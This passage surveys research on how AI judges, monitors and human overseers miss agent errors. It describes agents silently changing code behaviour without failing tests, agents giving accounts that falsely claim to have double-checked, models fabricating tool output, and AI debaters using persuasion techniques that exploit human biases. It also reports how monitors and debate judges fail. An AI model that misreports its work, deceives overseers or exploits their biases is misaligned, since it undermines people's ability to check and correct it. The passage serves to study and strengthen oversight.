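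Adding more judges does not settle whether a passage lacks the evidence needed for a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families. Each judge returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite verdict, mostly because the judge itself abstained and not because of the rules. On 26 claims, at least seven judges returned this answer. The passages may have been insufficient for those claims, or the judges may share a strict standard. The researchers did not check whether the passages were complete.

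Judges also make the opposite mistake, giving a firm verdict when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 AVeriTeC claims whose correct label was "conflicting". The judges chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21.3–48.0% of them, although the instructions described the conflicting label in detail and demonstrated it three times. They also gave firm verdicts at comparable rates when the correct label was "not enough evidence".

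One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges was given both parts and answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. The evidence was sufficient to show that the right verdict was "conflicting". Xu points out that further searching cannot correct such an error, because nothing was missing. When Xu asked two of the judges separately whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

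A judge that gives fewer verdicts without evidence may also abstain more often when it has enough evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims and one with 27 billion on only 156, because the larger judge abstained far more often. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the smaller judge still gave verdicts on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. Some of those verdicts may have come from memory and been true, but the larger judge's reluctance was clearly more appropriate here.

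### Missing a decision with the evidence in view

People who use AI agents to write software have much more to check than a claim and eight passages. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether a monitor can find the decisions in an agent's work that a user ought to verify. It has three tasks, each with 100 examples:

- **SpecGAP** deletes requirements from the document that describes a program. The monitor gets the shortened document and the finished code, and has to find choices that the document no longer specifies, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
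- **SilentSwap** leaves the document intact but changes five behaviours in the code without making any existing test fail. For example, the code might score an answer by similarity of meaning when the document calls for an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real conversations between users and coding agents, cut off just before the user objects to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

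The researchers traced the failures of three monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which all used the researchers' own method for selecting and organising evidence. They distinguished three stages of failure. In the first, the monitor never opens a necessary file. In the second, it opens the file but receives an extract without the relevant part. In the third, which the researchers call a judgment failure, it has the relevant material in view but doesn't locate the decision or describe it fully.

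Judgment failures were the most common kind of failure for every monitor. They made up 74–81% of failures on SpecGAP, 69–77% on SilentSwap and 100% on FeedbackTrace. The SilentSwap figures cover only failures to locate the changed code. A second model scored the same answers and produced similar shares.

Sun and colleagues also attribute each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so these shares are minimums for faulty judgement. For example, Luna missed 362 of the 484 deleted requirements in SpecGAP. It lacked necessary material in 68 of those cases, and under this rule all 68 count as missing evidence. But Luna also failed 294 times with the material in view and succeeded only 122 times overall. If it did no better on the 68 once given the material, it would catch about 20 of them. Missing evidence would then account for about 6% of Luna's failures, compared with 19% under the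 rule.

A monitor can have the reference evidence in view and still lack enough evidence. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor receives the earlier conversation and has no files to select, so it can hardly miss the evidence. Reviewers confirmed that each conversation contained support for the target decision before the user objected. But the conversation may contain other decisions worth checking, and may not show which one this user would mind. Some of the 100% could therefore reflect missing information about the user's wishes. SpecGAP and SilentSwap are less open to this objection, but their omissions and changes are artificial.

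### Separating suspicion from discrimination

A monitor can find every bad decision by flagging everything. In another test, Sun and colleagues gave monitors 50 FeedbackTrace examples that warranted telling the user and 50 that did not. Working from the raw record, Luna flagged 90% of the examples that warranted it, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 88% of those that did not. Kimi K3 flagged 50% of the examples that warranted it and 40% of those that did not.

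Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates these two properties. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of flawed work that a judge rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of correct work that it rejects. Two further measures combine them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well the judge tells flawed work from correct work, and a judge that cannot tell them apart scores zero. The *criterion*, $c$, measures how strong the signs of a problem must be before the judge rejects the work. A negative value means the judge rejects readily.

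By these formulas, Luna has a $d'$ of 0.11 and Kimi K3 has 0.25, so both barely discriminate. Their criteria are far apart, at −1.23 for Luna and 0.13 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's $d'$ rose from 0.26 with the raw record to 1.09 with organised evidence, though 50 examples of each kind give only rough estimates.

Neither measure identifies the cause of a judge's errors. In the news-summary test by Kumar and colleagues, adding the article raised $d'$ from 0.63 to 1.51, which shows that missing evidence had caused some of the judge's errors. A judge that had all the evidence but reasoned badly could also score 0.63.

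### How an account of the work changes the verdict

Agents often explain how they reached an answer. A confident explanation might lead a judge to approve errors, or it might give the judge more to doubt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five judges and 19 restaurant recommendations built from Yelp reviews.

In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The correct recommendation meets all the conditions, and the flawed one violates exactly one. One review always reveals the violation, in this case a complaint about an 80-dollar meal. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account, from none to a step-by-step report that, for flawed recommendations, included a false claim that the violated condition had been double-checked. They also varied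 whether each review carried the name of the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

Across all five judges, the results without restaurant names on the reviews were:

| Account of the work | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
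| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim of checking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The accounts did not keep the judges from catching errors. Hit rates stayed between 99.3% and 100%, and in 98% of the correct rejections the judge named the condition that the recommendation had violated. False alarms rose but $d'$ hardly changed, so the judges became more inclined to reject recommendations without becoming worse at telling good ones from bad ones.

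The effect was largest in the three open models. With the most elaborate account instead of none, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3. They rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Since both come from the same developer, the study cannot show what made them more robust.

Part of the problem was that the judge lacked information. In about 60% of the false alarms without restaurant names, the judge explained that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. It never gave this explanation once the reviews included names. With the most elaborate account, adding names reduced false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax and from 58% to 30% for Gemma.

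Even with names, false alarms rose as the account grew more detailed, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next. The reviews were the same at every level of detail, so missing evidence cannot explain the increase. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the judge rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed one of the conditions. It treated "not confirmed" as "wrong", the same mistake as refuting the Acme claim because nothing places Alder in France. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer account makes more claims that the judge can find unconfirmed.

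The test may have encouraged this mistake by allowing judges only to accept or reject. A reviewer who must verify every condition and cannot answer "not enough information" might reasonably reject. But judges can also make this mistake when they have that option. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, allows the verdict "insufficient". Its instructions still need an explicit rule and three worked examples to stop a judge from treating a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention it. In *EVIDENT*, a judge also rejected an agent's correct answer because the agent had not opened one page of a city's website.

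A judge's stated confidence may not indicate when it is wrong. Qwen3-Next's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence, however, fell by 15.7 points when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the extra suspicion from the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

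The near-perfect hit rate comes only from tasks where the evidence against a flawed recommendation was visible. A persuasive account might well hide an error from a judge that has to search for it, and 19 restaurant tasks cannot rule that out.

Judges also raise false alarms when no evidence is missing. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three models math problems with step-by-step solutions that people had verified as correct. Without explicit reasoning, the models reported errors in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of their judgments. One of the researchers read 50 false alarms from the worst model and found that 41 of the objections were simply wrong. In one, the model called a calculation correct but then flagged how it handled the units.

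In this study, the judges became more lenient after checking and repairing a different solution earlier in the conversation. Their false-alarm rates were 2.8 to 11.5 points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The criterion moved towards acceptance for every model that passed an initial screening, under every wording of the instructions, with no detectable gain in sensitivity ($d'$). One of the two models that failed the screening showed the reverse effect. Reasoning before answering reduced false alarms more in the two models tested this way, from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%.

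## Whether automated judges can name the cause

So far, researchers have diagnosed the failures, usually with annotated evidence or the ability to rerun the system. An engineer with thousands of failed runs may have only the records. It would help if a model could read each record and identify whether the evidence was never obtained, obtained but ignored, or used badly.

Sometimes the record makes the cause easy to identify. In one *DeFA* (2026) example, an agent retrieved a film ranking that contained the entry it needed, then left that entry out of its comparison. An automated judge compared the ranking with the agent's summary and blamed the step where the agent omitted the entry, which matched the benchmark's label.

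### Labels for what happened to the evidence

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model has to call a tool, such as a stock-price lookup. The tool returns a made-up value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, so the answer usually shows which value the model used. The other 250 tasks need no tool and test whether the model calls one anyway. For 18 of the 19 models, skipping the tool was the most common failure on the 750 tasks. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the tool's result in 30.4% of them. The best model, Grok-4.3, skipped the tool in 11.8% and ignored its result in 1.7%.

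*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated teams of three robots that vote on whether to go ahead with a task, such as serving a sandwich. Each robot has only part of the relevant information. The paper distinguishes *pooling* failures, where evidence doesn't reach the team in time, from *processing* failures, where the team has the evidence and misuses it. Two language models read the record of each run and assign labels, and a run can get more than one.

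The labels from both studies correspond roughly to the two causes:

| Label | What happened | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool skipped | The model made no valid tool call | Evidence gap; joint failure if it answered anyway |
| Result ignored | The answer does not reflect what the tool returned | Inference error |
| Output fabricated | The answer adds details that the tool did not return | Joint failure, for those details |
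| Never obtained (pooling) | No robot acquired the evidence | Evidence gap |
| Never shared (pooling) | A robot had the evidence but did not tell the others | Evidence gap for the team |
| Shared late (pooling) | The evidence arrived after the decision or action that depended on it | Evidence gap at that point |
| Ignored (processing) | The team did not use evidence that a robot had shared | Inference error |
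| Contested and lost (processing) | Another claim overrode correct evidence | Inference error, or an evidence gap if the robots could not tell which claim was true |
| Wrong reasoning (processing) | The team drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence | Inference error |

The match is only rough, because missing evidence often results from a bad decision. A model that skips a tool lacks evidence it could have obtained. Soni also instructs the judges to count a refusal to answer as a skipped tool, so a model that abstains gets the same label as one that invents a price.

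In the kitchen task, the robots failed to share at least one necessary fact in 62% of their wrong decisions. In one run, a robot knew that Bob reacts to cow's-milk cheese but saw no problem because its plate held only bread. Another robot had the cheese and didn't know about Bob. Teymoorianfard and colleagues examined 33 unshared facts and found that in 27 cases the robot had checked the fact only against what was in front of it. In these cases, the team lacked evidence because one robot had misjudged what was relevant. An engineer could count this as missing evidence when diagnosing the team, or as faulty reasoning when diagnosing that robot.

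### How far judges agree

Two judges who rarely use a label will agree on most cases by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses the label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the robot teams, kappa was:

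| Label | Between the two models | Between two people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Shared late | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignored | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Contested and lost | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Wrong reasoning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The models labelled 360 runs but the people labelled only 12, so the figures in the last two columns are rough. Even so, "wrong reasoning", the label that most directly describes an inference error, had the lowest agreement in every column. The two models agreed on it in 80% of cases, but a kappa of 0.17 implies that they would have agreed in about 76% by chance. A record shows when a robot first mentioned a fact, but to decide whether the team reasoned badly, a judge also has to work out what the team should have concluded.

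ToolFailBench shows a similar pattern. Soni used a three-rater version of kappa to measure agreement among two language models and a rule-based program. Kappa was 0.78 for skipped tools, 0.60 for fabricated output and 0.53 for ignored results. The raters still agreed on 86% of the cases involving ignored results, and kappa is low there partly because that label is rare. The program looks for the expected value in the answer, so it can miss a faithful paraphrase. The two models jointly overruled it in 8.4% of all judgments. The comparison included no human labels, so it cannot rule out a mistake that all three raters share.

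Accuracy is easier to measure when researchers plant the error, because they then know the right answer. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave judges 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games, each with one planted error. The judges had to name the faulty step and choose the type of error from a list of 17. Both judges identified the step much more often than the type. GPT-4.1 identified the step in 50.8% of runs and the type in 30.2%, while Claude Sonnet 5 identified them in 51.4% and 26.7%.

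### High scores without checking the run

Many benchmarks ask only where a run went wrong. Even this should require comparing steps. In one ALFAgent run, the agent's reasoning treats a book as ready to be put on the sofa. The statement looks reasonable until the judge notices that the agent never found the book. Xu and Gao wanted to know whether a high score shows that a judge made such comparisons, and proposed four tests:

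- *Input restriction*: try to predict the benchmark's label from only part of the record, such as the text of one step.
- *Cue following*: move or reword a telltale sign while leaving the error in place, and see whether the judge's answer changes.
- *Residual accuracy*: score the judge only on the runs that a simple predictor gets wrong.
- *Aggregation*: change the mix of failures or the scoring rule, and see whether the ranking of judges changes.

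Xu and Gao applied these tests to three benchmarks. The ALFAgent runs come from the first, Who&When Pro. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. It scores the reasoning at each step separately, without seeing the task or any other step, and picks the step with the highest score. On tasks it had not seen in training, it found the planted error in all 311 runs. On 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, it found 95.2%. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors when asked only for the step. The classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels, so its higher score doesn't make it a better diagnostician, but it does show that a judge could score 100% without comparing any steps. The wording of the faulty step may state the mistake plainly, or it may carry traces of how the benchmark's makers planted the error, and Xu and Gao's tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

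ALFAgent has another giveaway. Each error was planted by adding an instruction at one step, and the steps after it contain no recorded reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs, the last step with any recorded reasoning is therefore the faulty one.

Xu and Gao tested whether judges rely on where the reasoning stops by filling the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Xu and Gao then trained two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels. Both scored 99.7–100% on the original runs, 41 points above GPT-4.1. With the added reasoning, the smaller model lost 98–99 points and the larger one 31–36, although the error and everything before it were unchanged. Training had taught the models to depend on where the reasoning stopped. The added text was not especially confusing in itself, since the larger model had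 lost only 4.5 points before training.

At most 8.4% of the trained models' answers moved to the new last step, and the other wrong answers were other steps after the error. A researcher who counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed the problem, which was clear from the loss of accuracy.

The second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current turn were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier got wrong, so it was doing something that a classifier using word frequencies from one turn could not.

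The tie depends on the mix of failures. The classifier led by 17.6 points on planted errors and trailed by 34.5 on natural ones. If $w$ is the share of planted errors, its overall lead in points is

$$17.6w - 34.5(1-w),$$

which is zero when $w$ is about 0.66. The benchmark happens to contain 66.3% planted errors. With more natural failures, GPT-4.1 would have come out ahead. All the coding failures were planted, however, so differences between subjects may explain part of the gap.

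On the third benchmark, Aegis, the judge has to name every agent that was at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%, and simply blaming every agent in the conversation scores 49.2%. The gap is wider when the judge must name exactly the right set of agents, which GPT-4.1 does in 20.7% of conversations and blaming everyone does in 1.5%.

### More than one defensible cause

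In Xu and Gao's accuracy figures, a judge counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the benchmark's label, even if its answer is also reasonable. Such reasonable disagreements could be common. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three hired specialists independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought led to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the task should be done. For example, one specialist might expect the system to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code.

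When missing evidence and faulty reasoning both contribute to a failure, careful readers can also disagree about which one to blame. Experiments may not identify a single cause either. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success, and several steps in the same run can meet that condition.

A failure to share evidence can hide a failure to use it, because robots cannot ignore evidence that nobody has shared. Teymoorianfard and colleagues introduced a discussion procedure that made robots share more of what they knew. In a hospital task with many misleading documents, the proportion of wrong decisions that involved unshared evidence fell from 89% to 34%, but the proportion that involved ignored evidence rose from 28% to 55%.

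The MP-Bench benchmark by In and colleagues ranks steps by how many specialists marked them, rather than choosing one correct step. It scores models from 0 to 1 on how well their rankings match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on longer runs from hand-designed systems, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically designed systems, where random guessing scored 0.31. Combining models from different developers improved the results further.

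The researchers conclude that models seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on one of those benchmarks, Who&When, the best accuracy at naming the step was only about 14%. The new scores are clearly better than chance, but they come from different runs and a more forgiving measure than the 14% figure, and a score of 0.44 still allows for many errors. Disagreement among specialists also doesn't prove that every step they marked is a defensible cause. A specialist may have overlooked one step or marked another by mistake, and nobody reran the systems to check.

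### Sorting failures and proving a cause

Labels of this quality are useful for deciding which failures to review first. *AECG* (2026) describes a system that stores reusable skills for agents and uses two judges to decide whether a failure should count against a skill. Both judges must attribute the failure to the same skill, neither may abstain, and their average confidence must be at least 0.70. Even then, the system does not treat the result as proof of the cause. Similarly, an engineer could trust the label "tool skipped" more readily than "wrong reasoning", because the log shows whether the tool call took place.

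Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished record cannot separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanies it. Of the successful attacks on AI agents they examined, 84.9% arrived through responses from services the agents used. That is almost the same as the share of all test tasks that delivered the attack this way (84.6%), so the figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between services and local files.

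The judges' labels for the robot teams may have described the discussions correctly, but they were also a poor guide to whether more evidence would help. When teams running GPT-5.6 Luna made wrong decisions in the living-room task, the judges mostly recorded processing failures. Evidence went unshared in only 5% of these runs and arrived late in 14%. Yet when every robot received all the images and private facts from the start, accuracy rose from 55% to 100%. Perhaps the robots could not settle disputes about things that only one of them had seen.

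*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether it leads to a repair. The judge chooses one step of a failed run and a replacement action. The researchers restore the situation just before that step, make the replacement and let the same agent continue five times. Since the agent might have recovered anyway, they subtract its success rate in five more runs that repeat the original action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always blaming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on benchmarks scored by labels. In *ReplayRCA*, however, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

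A successful repair shows that the run could still have been saved at that step, but the problem may have begun at a different one. It also doesn't show whether the agent lacked evidence or misused it. The replacement step might open a memo that the agent never read, or correct a refund that the agent miscalculated from documents it already had. Telling these cases apart requires checking what information the agent already had, or restoring only the missing evidence and rerunning the agent.

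Reruns can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five reruns from each state always agreed with one another, so a researcher who compared only the reruns would not have noticed a problem. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and restoring that position removed every difference.

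## What human overseers notice and miss

Like automated judges, human overseers can lack evidence or misjudge the evidence they have. A lack of evidence is especially hard to notice. If an overseer reads only two passages, one saying that Mira founded Acme and the other that she was born in Alder, the passages fit together and nothing in them shows that a third is missing.

### Hearing one side

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people notice that they have only half the arguments. In the study, 1,261 people in the United States read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for one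 side, and nobody told them anything was missing.

People with half the arguments rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. But which half they had read strongly affected their recommendations. About 88% of those who had read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against.

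Gehlbach and colleagues then gave half of these people the missing arguments. About two-thirds stayed with their side, but as a whole they now recommended merging about as often as the control group. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Missing information therefore seems to explain much of the original difference. However, the two groups had started on opposite sides, so the combined figure could hide some remaining disagreement.

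Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no way of knowing that other arguments existed. Earlier experiments had already dealt with this objection. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. In one case, a drug store had a union representative arrested for trespassing because he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Many of the students read only one side's, and were told so repeatedly in the instructions.

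Students who read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side. They predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the averages were 12.6 and 7.7. Students who knew one side were also more confident than those who knew both, giving narrower ranges for the true number of votes. Their predictions were no more accurate, and in some conditions they were less accurate.

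Brenner and colleagues think this confidence arises because one side's arguments support one another, while arguments from two sides conflict. People feel surer of a consistent account even when they know it is incomplete. When the researchers asked some students directly, 60% said they would be more confident after seeing both sides, which is the right principle, but they didn't apply it.

The missing arguments in this study contained no new facts, because both sides relied only on a background summary that all the students had read. The arguments were also fairly predictable, so the students could have worked out much of the other side's case themselves. Their bias therefore looks more like an inference error than an evidence gap. The last experiment supports this reading, because half of the students rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be before they predicted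 the vote. This cut the difference between the two kinds of prediction from 7.1 votes to 2.7, without giving anyone new evidence. On average, these students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Brenner and colleagues conclude that people had mostly failed to consider the other side, and had not underrated it.

An overseer could ask a similar question about an AI system's answer, but it is harder to answer because, while everyone knows that a lawsuit has another side, someone checking an answer about Acme may not know that a passage about Alder exists. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a study of how people respond to incomplete messages, notes that cues can counteract the neglect of missing information, but somebody has to provide them.

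### When a search finds nothing

Overseers can also look for missing evidence themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation in Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

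GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After their research, the freelancers were right on 73% with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Research raised their confidence in GPT-4's right answers and, to a lesser extent, in its wrong ones.

Many of the freelancers counted a lack of contrary evidence in the answer's favour. One, who had accepted a wrong answer, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. This is not unreasonable in itself. A search that finds nothing wrong does support an answer, but only as far as the search would probably have exposed an error. Suppose a search exposes a wrong answer with probability $q$ and never casts doubt on a right one. If 75% of answers are right, then after a search that finds no problem

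$$P(\text{answer is right}) = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25(1-q)}.$$

Confidence should rise from 75% to 94% if $q = 0.8$, but only to 77% if $q = 0.1$. The freelancers' searches were probably closer to $q = 0.1$. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

If an overseer fails to find the decisive evidence and then treats that failure as strong confirmation of a claim, the overseer has both an evidence gap and an inference error. Some automated judges make the reverse mistake and reject a claim because nothing confirms it.

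Good results from people working with AI may not show that the people can find errors. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consulted a chatbot about factual questions outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone catching a mistake, and it offers no protection once the AI's knowledge far exceeds the person's.

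### What debate changed

In a debate between two AI systems, each side can bring up what the other left out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods in five experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market, and the second was that it paid for exploratory research and decided that such flights were not viable. In the main experiment, the participant then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, the participant questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, whether or not that statement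 was correct.

| Method | Decisions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it. Yet confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in debate (from 58 to 68). This fits the finding by Brenner and colleagues that a single consistent account makes people more confident.

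The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the study's evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than its evidence for that improvement. The debate group started well below 50% and the consultancy group at about 50%. They finished nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate. The weighted vote gave more influence to people who reported more confidence. Discussing the debate in small groups did not help in the same way. People were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

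The design does not show whether debate supplied missing facts or corrected faulty reasoning. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, which gave decisive evidence to any participant who had never heard of Concorde. The same debater also argued that Concorde's success contradicted the other statement, which could have helped a participant who knew about Concorde but had never made the connection. In either case, the result would count as one corrected answer. Adding a group that received only the facts would help separate the two effects. The debater defending the false statement also had to produce support for it, and participants were told not to look anything up, so a debate could also supply false evidence.

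Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that the models had probably already learned most of the relevant facts in training. If they are right, the human judges improved largely because the debates filled gaps in their evidence. But this explanation doesn't account for Gemma's decline, and people differ from models in many ways besides what they know.

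### Persuasion with the evidence held nearly fixed

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence nearly constant and changed how one side argued. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The human judges had not read the story and relied on what the debaters told them.

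In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique that exploits a known bias in human judgement. The techniques were:

- returning repeatedly to facts stated at the start
- using fallacies
- adding jargon
- arguing at unnecessary length

The side using the technique sometimes had the right answer and sometimes didn't. The opening speeches and the other side's speeches stayed the same. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues tested each debate on six language models and kept only the debates in which the technique persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none.

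Each of 369 people then judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimated effects for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. Missing facts are unlikely to explain the overall shift, although the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason.

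The effect also depended on which side used a technique. In the ordinary debates, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. When that side used a technique, 67% chose it, so the technique brought no visible gain. When the second side used one, support for the first side fell to 50%. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this comparison is rough.

Afterwards, 242 people explained their decisions in English, and two researchers sorted the explanations by the main reason given. Of these, 196 came from debates with a biased argument, and in 121 (62%) the judge sided with the debater using it. If biased arguments had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, because each side used them about equally often. Among all 297 judges of such debates, including those who gave no explanation, the figure was about 59%.

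People who relied on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. The link between relying on physical evidence and judging correctly is tentative, because it comes mostly from one story about a stolen necklace, in which a guest's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of the others suspected a colonel because his suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, at 63% compared with 76%. Only three people relied on it in the other two stories, which were also the hardest. Relying on physical evidence did not protect people from the techniques either, since 69% of those who did so sided with the biased debater.

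Few judges could tell that anything was wrong with the arguments. They reported bias in 55% of the debates that contained a technique and 49% of those that did not, a sensitivity ($d'$) of only about 0.17. About 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the technique. They followed that side less often than the other judges did (48% of cases compared with 63%), but were no better at naming the technique. Suspicion of an argument's style is therefore a poor substitute for checking its substance, particularly when the biased side may also be right.

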